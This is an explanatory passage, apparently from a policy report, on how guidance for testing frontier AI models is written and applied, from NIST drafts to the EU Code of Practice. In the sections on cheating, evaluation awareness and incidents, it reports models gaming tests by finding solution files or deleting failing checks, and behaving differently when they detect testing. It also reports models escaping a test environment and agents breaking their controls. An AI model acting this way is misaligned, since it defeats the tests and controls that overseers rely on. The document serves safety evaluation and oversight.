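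The US is not on the published participant lists for the second and third exercises, including the one in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. It was more active on the guidance that followed, and in December 2025 CAISI hosted members and industry representatives in San Diego to seek agreement on automated evaluations. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2.

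The Network completed its first best-practice document around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators and builds on the initial public draft of AI 800-2. To address the differences that the joint exercises exposed, it advises testers who compare models to always score answers the same way, though they may need to prompt each model differently to bring out its full ability.

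The Network's members reached agreement by keeping the document's scope narrow. It covers ready-made tests that a computer can score. It leaves out safeguard testing, most of the special problems of agents, studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, and the interpretation of results. The omitted topics include much of what a developer needs to know before releasing a frontier model, and the Network says it may cover them in future publications. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members have also left basic questions open, including what evaluators with little money should test first and how much of their methods they should publish.

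### Comparing company policies: METR's "Common Elements"

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, describes what the three frameworks had in common and quotes the relevant passages.

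METR has revised its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as more companies published frameworks. It issued new versions in November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025, the last of which covers 12 companies, according to Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*. The shared elements include when to test, how to bring out a model's full abilities and who checks that the company follows its own policy. The document also records that Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic rely more than the others on numerical benchmark scores.

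METR could write "Common Elements" without a committee, a vote or a comment period because it was reporting on public documents. Any reader can check its account against the companies' policies, which makes it hard to dispute, and it is quick to update. But if 12 companies promise to test before deployment, "Common Elements" can record only that shared commitment. It can't show whether the companies run the tests or whether the tests are any good.

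A comparison can still influence what companies do. A developer writing its first framework can use "Common Elements" as a checklist, and may then find it hard to explain why it left an element out. The risk is that the average policy comes to look like the right one. METR tries to guard against this by stating on its index of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. The index also lists companies that made the Seoul promise but had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI in one version. That puts pressure on companies that a summary of existing policies would leave out.

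### Company working groups: the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's founding companies announced it on 26 July 2023. Longterm Wiki lists the Forum's tasks as identifying best practices, supporting safety research and sharing information, and notes doubts about whether profit-driven companies can regulate themselves. By September 2025 the Forum had published four technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, covering risk thresholds, capability tests, mitigations and outside assessment.

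The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on outside assessment shows the strengths and weaknesses of this method. It describes member firms' practices, which outsiders rarely see directly. It explains how an assessor can confirm a developer's own tests by examining how staff ran them and whether the evidence supports their conclusions. An assessor can also retest the model with independent methods or bring expertise that the developer lacks. This detail is useful to a company that has never hired an evaluator.

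The report's weakness is that it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate" and leaves their timing and depth to the developer, so a company could follow it and never hire an assessor. It is unsurprising that companies wrote it this way, and some of the flexibility is reasonable, since a small update to an old model may not justify another round of testing. The Forum does not seem to have circulated a draft for public comment, so evaluators probably had no formal chance to object to the wording before publication.

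### Conditions set by evaluators: AEF-1

The evaluators have written their own text on the same relationship, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. The first of its many authors is Conrad Stosz, who chairs the group and is head of governance at the research non-profit Transluce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates Version 1 to December 2025.

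SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, helped develop AEF-1 and has described how it applies the conditions. It asks for a version of the model close to the planned release, and for another without safety training or filters, so it can measure what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. It chooses its own methods and accepts no payment that depends on the results. A developer may read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

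Developers do not always grant such terms, so an evaluator may have to work without these minimum conditions. Its main remedy is disclosure: if SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it says so in its public report. Disclosure is weaker than refusing the work, but a refusal would leave the public with no outside test.

Evaluators have little power to make demands of the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most evaluators are small non-profits and that it is still unclear who should pay them. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside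 evaluators, which OpenAI denies.

The contract between developer and evaluator determines how much of AEF-1 applies in a given test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access, security, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. Most of these contracts are private, so outsiders depend on the evaluator to report which conditions the developer accepted.

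### Speed, openness, independence and access

The five methods have different strengths, and none does well on all four counts.

| Text | Speed | Openness | Independence from developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Six months between drafts; apparently no final version after more than two years | Anyone could comment | High, but the government of the day sets priorities | Through voluntary agreements with some developers |
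| The Network's best-practice document | About 20 months after the Network began | Institutes wrote it; some industry representatives joined the discussions | High, with the same exposure to politics | Little in the joint exercises, which relied largely on released models |
| METR's "Common Elements" | Four versions in 16 months | METR wrote it, but readers can check it against public policies | Fairly high, though METR needs developers' cooperation for its testing | Not needed |
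| Frontier Model Forum reports | Four within about two years of the announcement | Members' practices, with no apparent public consultation | None | The members build the models |
| AEF-1 | Version 1 in December 2025 | Evaluators wrote it | Fairly high, though some evaluators accept developers' money | Each evaluator has to negotiate it |

How quickly guidance is published depends mostly on how many people have to agree. METR could publish as soon as it had read the policies, while NIST had to consult widely and then lost its political backing. Public consultation explains only part of the delay in AI 800-1, since the institute dealt with more than 70 sets of comments and wrote three new appendices in about six months. A public comment period can be fairly quick if the agency has the staff and its political superiors still want the result.

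Government institutes and evaluators need companies' permission to examine unreleased models, which makes it harder for them to be independent. The US institute's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer that disliked its guidance could stop cooperating. There is little public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility gives authors who need access a reason to be tactful.

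These texts also draw on one another. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum offered its four reports to NIST as material for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. If NIST accepts the reports, a practice that began inside a few companies could enter a zero draft, go to a private standards body, and eventually return to those companies as a standard. This would be a good use of their knowledge if people outside industry examined the practice along the way. NIST's consultations are the most open place for outsiders to do this, since the Frontier Model Forum does not appear to hold any and a standards committee takes comments mainly through its members.

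## What does the guidance tell developers to do?

The guidance is most detailed on tests that a computer can run and score before a model's release. It gives less detail on later steps, such as deciding whether the results justify a release and monitoring how people use the model afterwards.

### Stating what a test is for

NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI published as a draft in January 2026, covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks scored in a set way. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In February 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science first set out the practices its members agreed on and the questions they had not settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced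 AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network published a best-practice document later that year, and its advice is as useful to developers testing their own models as to outside evaluators.

The Network wants testers to first write down why they are running a test and what they want to measure. For example, a developer might want to know whether its model could help someone break into a company's computer systems. "Cyber skill" is too vague to test. A usable definition might be the ability to find certain kinds of flaws in software of a given complexity without human help. The developer should also record what the definition excludes, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. The score then supports claims only about the defined ability.

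The Network's glossary also describes preregistration as best practice. It means that testers document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. This makes it harder for a developer to look at the scores and then pick the measure that makes the model look safest.

Next the testers choose tasks. The Network advises them to survey the public benchmarks, read some of the questions and check that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart, since benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Human judgements of difficulty are unreliable. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* analysed the results of 22 models on a set of graduate-level science questions and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the models. A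 developer that uses "expert" questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge may therefore be wrong about which ones are hard for models.

Automatic scoring can also distort the choice of tasks, because it draws testers towards abilities that a computer can score easily. For example, a quiz on chemistry facts is easy to mark, but it is much harder to measure whether a novice could act on a model's advice in a laboratory, which is closer to what a developer worried about chemical weapons needs to know. The Network's partial remedy is to compare the automatic scores with human judgements on a sample of answers.

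### Bringing out the model's ability

A score depends on how hard the testers try. The Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which testers run a few tasks, read the answers, change something and run the tasks again. They might reword an ambiguous instruction or let the model reason for longer before it answers. The Network asks them to record each change, including settings they tried and dropped, along with the reason for it and its effect.

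Tuning can also go too far. Testers who adjust their prompts until a model does well on 100 tasks may have found prompts that suit only those 100. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets of tasks:

- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves;
- about 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning the prompts and settings;
- about 20 to 30% for the final score, which the testers leave alone until the tuning is over.

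The Network calls tuning on the final set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a starting point, and a tester with very many tasks needs a smaller share for tuning.

Some influences on the score are easy to miss. Two cloud providers may run the same model with different settings, so one version may handle less text at once or give worse answers. A model may also refuse a task because of its safeguards, which a careless tester would count as inability. The Network asks testers to name the provider and say whether the safeguards were on.

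### Leaked questions and models that cheat

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include the questions in public benchmarks. A model that has seen the questions may score higher than it would on new ones, a problem known as contamination. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, which at least errs on the side of caution, but it could make the model look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

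The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private. In July 2026 NIST began a programme in which developers can volunteer models for testing on data that NIST keeps private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will first cover models that handle images as well as text, so it may be some time before it helps test for dangerous abilities.

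Models can also pass tests by cheating. The Network lists cases where models search online for the answers, find solution files left in the test environment or remove the checks that their work has failed. It advises testers to turn off internet access where the task does not need it, isolate the environment and search the transcripts for cheating.

A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The Network asks testers to report any transcript in which the model's output mentions that it may be under evaluation. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that. This weakens every recommendation about testing, since even a careful test with private questions could give a misleading result.

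### A worked example: 40 tasks out of 100

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can solve at least 50% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its testers run the model once on each of 100 tasks, and the model solves 40. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the simple 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.40 and *n* at 100, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 30.4% to 49.6%. The upper end is just under the threshold, so the developer reports that the model is below the danger level.

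A second team then rewrites the instructions and lets the model reason for longer. The model solves 55 tasks, with an interval of about 45 to 65%. The threshold now lies inside the interval, so the result is inconclusive.

The first interval did not reveal this because it describes only the model as the first team ran it. It accounts for chance in which tasks the testers chose and how the model answered, but not for weak prompts. If the first team had run 10,000 tasks and the model had still solved 40%, the interval would have narrowed to 39 to 41%, and the developer would have been much more confident in the same mistake.

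Several of the Network's other recommendations could have exposed the problem. A record of the elicitation would have shown that the first team had hardly tried to improve its prompts. Reading the transcripts of the 60 failures might have shown refusals, misread instructions or badly formatted answers. The Network also tells testers to compare early results with published scores for the same model and investigate large gaps. This would have helped if a score for the model had been published.

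If the second team tuned its prompts on the same 100 tasks it used for the score, some of its 15-point gain may disappear on new tasks. If it followed the Network's advice and tuned on separate tasks, it might have only 20 left for the final score, and 11 correct out of 20 would give an interval of about 33 to 77%. Good elicitation practice therefore leaves fewer tasks for the final score, which makes it less precise. The Network recommends a power analysis, in which testers calculate in advance how many tasks they need to detect a difference of a given size.

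| Test | Score | Simple 95% interval | Reading against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated tasks, weak elicitation | 40% | 30 to 50% | Below |
| The same 100 tasks, better elicitation | 55% | 45 to 65% | Undecided |
| 20 tasks kept back from tuning, better elicitation | 55% | 33 to 77% | Undecided |
| 400 unrelated tasks, better elicitation | 55% | 50 to 60% | Just above |

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of five variations on each of 20 programs. A model that can break one variation can probably break the others. If the correlation between results on variations of the same program is 0.5, the 100 tasks contain about as much information as 33 unrelated ones (100 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.5). The interval around 40% then widens to about 23 to 57%, which makes the first result inconclusive even without better elicitation.

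NIST AI 800-3, the agency's statistical report of February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Generalised accuracy usually matters more for a danger threshold, because an attacker will not keep to the benchmark's tasks. The simple interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and choosing them adds no random variation.

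One run per task also hides how consistent the model is. A consistent model that always solves the same 40 of 100 tasks and never the others would be expected to score 40, as would an erratic model with a 40% chance on each task. If the testers ran each task ten times, the interval would stay at about 30 to 50% for the consistent model but shrink to about 37 to 43% for the erratic one. The difference matters for misuse because an attacker can try again. Given five attempts at each task, the consistent model still solves 40 tasks, but the erratic one solves about 92 at least once (1 − 0.6⁵, if the attempts are independent).

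NIST found an example of this in a public benchmark. Its set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid, but the models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question. To separate the two kinds of variation, NIST recommends a type of statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. This often gives narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions, which testers have to check. In the consultation on AI 800-2, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also raised consistency and offered NIST the researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are.

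None of this settles how much elicitation is enough. In the example, a third team might have reached 60%. The Network says that testers should bring out as much of a model's ability as is relevant to what they are measuring, which is not always the maximum. For a dangerous ability, the relevant level is presumably what a capable attacker could reach, but the developer has to guess how much time, money and skill that attacker has. The Network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

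A developer could set itself a rule, such as stopping once three rounds of changes in a row fail to raise the tuning score, and outsiders could at least check that it followed the rule. But a flat score may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas, and someone may find a better method after the release. Setting the threshold below the level that worries the developer would leave some room for this, though nobody knows how much is needed.

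### Testing the safeguards

Tests of dangerous abilities show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Developers also need to know how hard those safeguards are to bypass. The Network's document addresses this only by asking testers to record any bypass attempts, with the methods and results.

A low score with the safeguards on is weak evidence that they work, because ordinary benchmarks, unlike red teaming, do not include attempts to defeat them. If the model in the example solves 55 tasks with its safeguards off and 3 with them on, the case for release depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

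Even small failure rates can matter. If safeguards block 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If red teamers fail in all 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The same refusal rate gives more protection if the developer also detects repeated attempts and closes the account, so testers should examine the safeguards together.

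### Arguing that a release is safe

The developer then has to make a decision based on its test results. One way is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

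A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the model in the example, the main claim might be that releasing it will not make serious cyberattacks more common. That claim could rest on three others:

- an attacker would need help with tasks like the ones in the test;
- the model cannot do enough of those tasks to be useful;
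- the testers brought out as much ability as an attacker could.

The developer could support the first with expert opinion and the second with the score of 40%. The third has almost no support, and the developer would discover this by writing the argument down. Finding such gaps is the method's main attraction for frontier AI.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law, think that AI researchers have adopted the method's name without enough of its substance. They point to a cybersecurity template that gives evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, readers could easily miss an assumption about elicitation.

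Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases begin too late, when the model is finished and the developer argues that its tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of that process. They want AI safety cases to begin before training, when a developer can still change its methods to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons, and to continue until the developer retires the model.

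The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can often calculate when a part will fail, while developers cannot yet reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from training. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests than aircraft makers do. Starting the safety case earlier still seems sensible, because it gives the developer more ways to respond to a problem than adding safeguards at the end.

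Others doubt that safety cases are worth using. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a related worry about "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision managers have already made. A developer that writes its own safety case while preparing for a launch would be open to this charge. An outside reviewer with the power to ask for more evidence would help.

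### What result should stop a release?

Even with a good safety case, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. The Network's document does not cover this question, and NIST's draft on misuse, AI 800-1, leaves it to developers. NIST also lists how to interpret and act on evaluation results as an open question in the science of AI measurement.

The gap matters most when the interval around a score includes the threshold, as with the score of 55% and its interval of 45 to 65%. Two developers could then follow every recommendation on testing and still make opposite decisions. A cautious developer might release a model only if the whole interval is below the threshold, and would hold this one back. A less cautious developer might hold a model back only if the whole interval is above the threshold, and would release this one.

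The cautious rule also gives developers a reason to run more tasks, since a wide interval counts against release, whereas the other rule rewards small tests. With only 20 tasks, a model could solve 14 (70%) and still pass, because the interval would start just below 50%. Official guidance could close this loophole without setting a danger threshold for anyone, just by asking developers to fix the threshold, the number of tasks and the treatment of undecided results before they test. Preregistration already comes close to this.

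### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong decision by releasing a model gradually. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions between February and November, from the smallest to the largest. A developer today might start with its own staff, then admit selected testers, and only later open the model to the public. The earlier stages let the developer find problems while few people are exposed to them.

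Some of the clearest official advice on deploying AI in stages is written for organisations that adopt it. In May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agencies advise organisations to introduce agents incrementally and keep reassessing them as threats change. A frontier developer can apply the same principle, but would have to decide for itself how long each stage should last and which findings should prevent the next one.

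Staged access works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. A developer that plans to publish the weights therefore has more reason to resolve its doubts before doing so.

### Monitoring after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing must continue after release. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings, while real users do things that nobody planned for. The same input can produce different outputs, so a rare failure may not appear until millions of people use the model. Some models have also detected that they were being tested. Feakins and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the history of other industries, where engineers keep reassessing a system's safety until it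 goes out of use.

This NIST report, AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in spring 2025 and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, according to the question that each tries to answer:

| Kind of monitoring | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? |
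| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

For a frontier developer, security monitoring is the closest continuation of testing before release. A developer that released the model in the example because it trusted the safeguards would need to watch for users who get past them. It should use what it finds to improve both the safeguards and the tests.

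Rao and colleagues mostly describe problems rather than prescribe methods. They found that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage, and that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. Companies share too little information about incidents, and deceptive behaviour is hard to identify. Basic questions are still open, including who should monitor, how often, and how much a human should check. When a developer writes "we will monitor the model after release" in a system card, no agreed method defines what that monitoring should involve.

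### Incidents during training and testing

A model can also cause harm before release. According to reports that PYMNTS cites, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by a lawyer who takes part in NIST's AI consortium, summarises them.

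The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or controls. (Federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, on White House orders.) The system itself causes the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident it is the target. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition. They also define a near miss, so that developers can learn from events that almost caused harm.

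The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In general terms, the agencies advise developers to do the following:

- give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find gaps in the controls;
- watch what agents do, and protect the monitoring from interference;
- stop an agent that breaks its limits, pause similar ones and keep the evidence;
- restart only after checking that the controls work and would have caught the incident;
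- tell the people affected and the government, and share lessons publicly where appropriate.

Incidents during training are harder to handle because training changes the model, so a careless response could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or train the model to hide it. The agencies ask developers to design recovery procedures that avoid both.

The agencies also come closer than the testing guides to saying when developers should stop. They advise developers to assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to begin or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. This makes named people responsible for the decision, but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors, who could ask the leaders to justify their choice.

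Speed may be the hardest problem. Some of the more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October practices therefore include automatic shutdown. NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide, which it wrote for conventional software, and to examine what logs developers should keep so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did.

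## How does the EU code of practice turn legal duties into steps?

A developer that ignores the testing guides from NIST and the International Network breaks no law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does bind developers, but it is only a few lines long. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the companies that develop such models, or commission them, and place them on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a provider must:

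- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

An engineer could not plan a test from this list. The Article does not specify which protocols to use, how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, who should run the tests or what result should stop a release. One company might take "without undue delay" to mean a day and another a month. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of this detail for companies that choose to follow it.

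### Which developers have these duties

Article 55 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second together perform 10¹⁹ a second, so a training run on them would reach the threshold after a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

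The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still includes these rules in its marked-up text of the Act. The Commission was reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

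A company that keeps a powerful model in-house may still have to meet the duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can count as placing a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for minor internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. This reading relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties, so a company could contest it.

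### Drafting the code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice and may invite providers and national authorities to help write them. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the work. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it technically and governing it within companies. The chairs of those three groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people took part, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

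The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, shortly before the duties began to apply on 2 August. If the code had not been ready by then, the Commission could have written binding common rules instead, which gave companies a reason to keep negotiating.

Participants disagreed about which risks every company must assess. The first two drafts had a compulsory list that included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it, along with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process. The final text is a compromise. It makes four risks compulsory:

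- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also consider five broad types of risk, including risk to fundamental rights. A company may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must describe to the AI Office how it identified risks.

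The chairs also left out numerical targets. Article 56 mentions key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none, and the chairs told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The AI Office therefore has no agreed figure for judging whether the code is working, such as the share of releases that outside evaluators tested.

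The code's third draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, so the count doesn't show how far the chairs softened the text. They more clearly softened the protection for staff who raise concerns. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against them, whereas the final text lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy "risk culture".

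In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl complained that the large model providers had attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less chance to argue their case.

### The steps in the Safety and Security chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

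A signatory must first write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out when during development it will run light tests, which tiers of risk it recognises and what safeguards each tier would need. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval and review it at least once a year. METR (2025) has published a template with example wording that companies can adapt.

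The company then identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each might cause harm. To analyse a risk, it gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and evaluates the model itself. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be in numbers or in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

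The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, a step that the testing guides leave out. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It compares the model with these tiers and adds a safety margin for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that people may bypass. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

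Safeguards have to withstand deliberate attacks, such as attempts to retrain the model to comply with harmful requests. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft, and its plans must cover a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

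The company puts its findings in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report has to justify the release and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The company updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public may see much less, since a signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

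A separate commitment covers who is responsible inside the company. One way to meet it is to put a senior executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. After a serious incident, the company must send an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### One duty, from the Act to a testing schedule

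The duty to "perform model evaluation" becomes more specific at each level of the code.

| Level | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(a) of the Act | Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing |
| Commitment 3 | Analyse each systemic risk it has identified |
| Measure 3.2 | Run at least state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
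| Appendix 3 | Meet standards for rigour, elicitation, tests of safeguards, staff, time and outside evaluators |
| Measure 7.3 | Report the results and methods to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |

The developer whose model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks would find most of its obligations in Appendix 3. The code requires an assessment of the risk of large-scale cyberattack, so the developer could not skip the test. Its elicitation would have to at least match what the attackers in its own scenario could achieve, and reflect how customers are likely to use the model, including the tools they would connect to it. It would have to adapt its prompts, tools and computing time, and perhaps train the model further for the task. The first team would not meet these requirements because it hardly tried to improve its prompts.

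The code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Its examples, such as large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data, mostly match what the International Network later recommended to evaluators. Testers need enough computing power to repeat their runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

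The developer still makes several of the most important decisions. It chooses the number of tasks, describes the attacker whose skill it has to match, and sets both the 50% limit and the safety margin. If the margin is five percentage points, any score above 45% is unacceptable, so a model that scores 40% passes. With a margin of 15 points, the same model fails. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify which of these qualifies, so the AI Office would have to examine the developer's reasons.

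The code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. It defines "independent" to exclude anyone who depends on the company financially, but it is unclear how this applies to a small non-profit that earns much of its income from a few developers. The evaluators should get adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as the company's own team. The company may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

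One of two exceptions lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can do this work, companies may well need this exception, but it could also give them a reason to search half-heartedly.

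A company can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and pose no materially different risk scenario. The reference model can be one that was already on the market when the code came out, even if it had not gone through the full process. That seems lenient, but the exception should matter mainly for smaller models, because a developer's most capable new model will usually beat its predecessors on the benchmarks.

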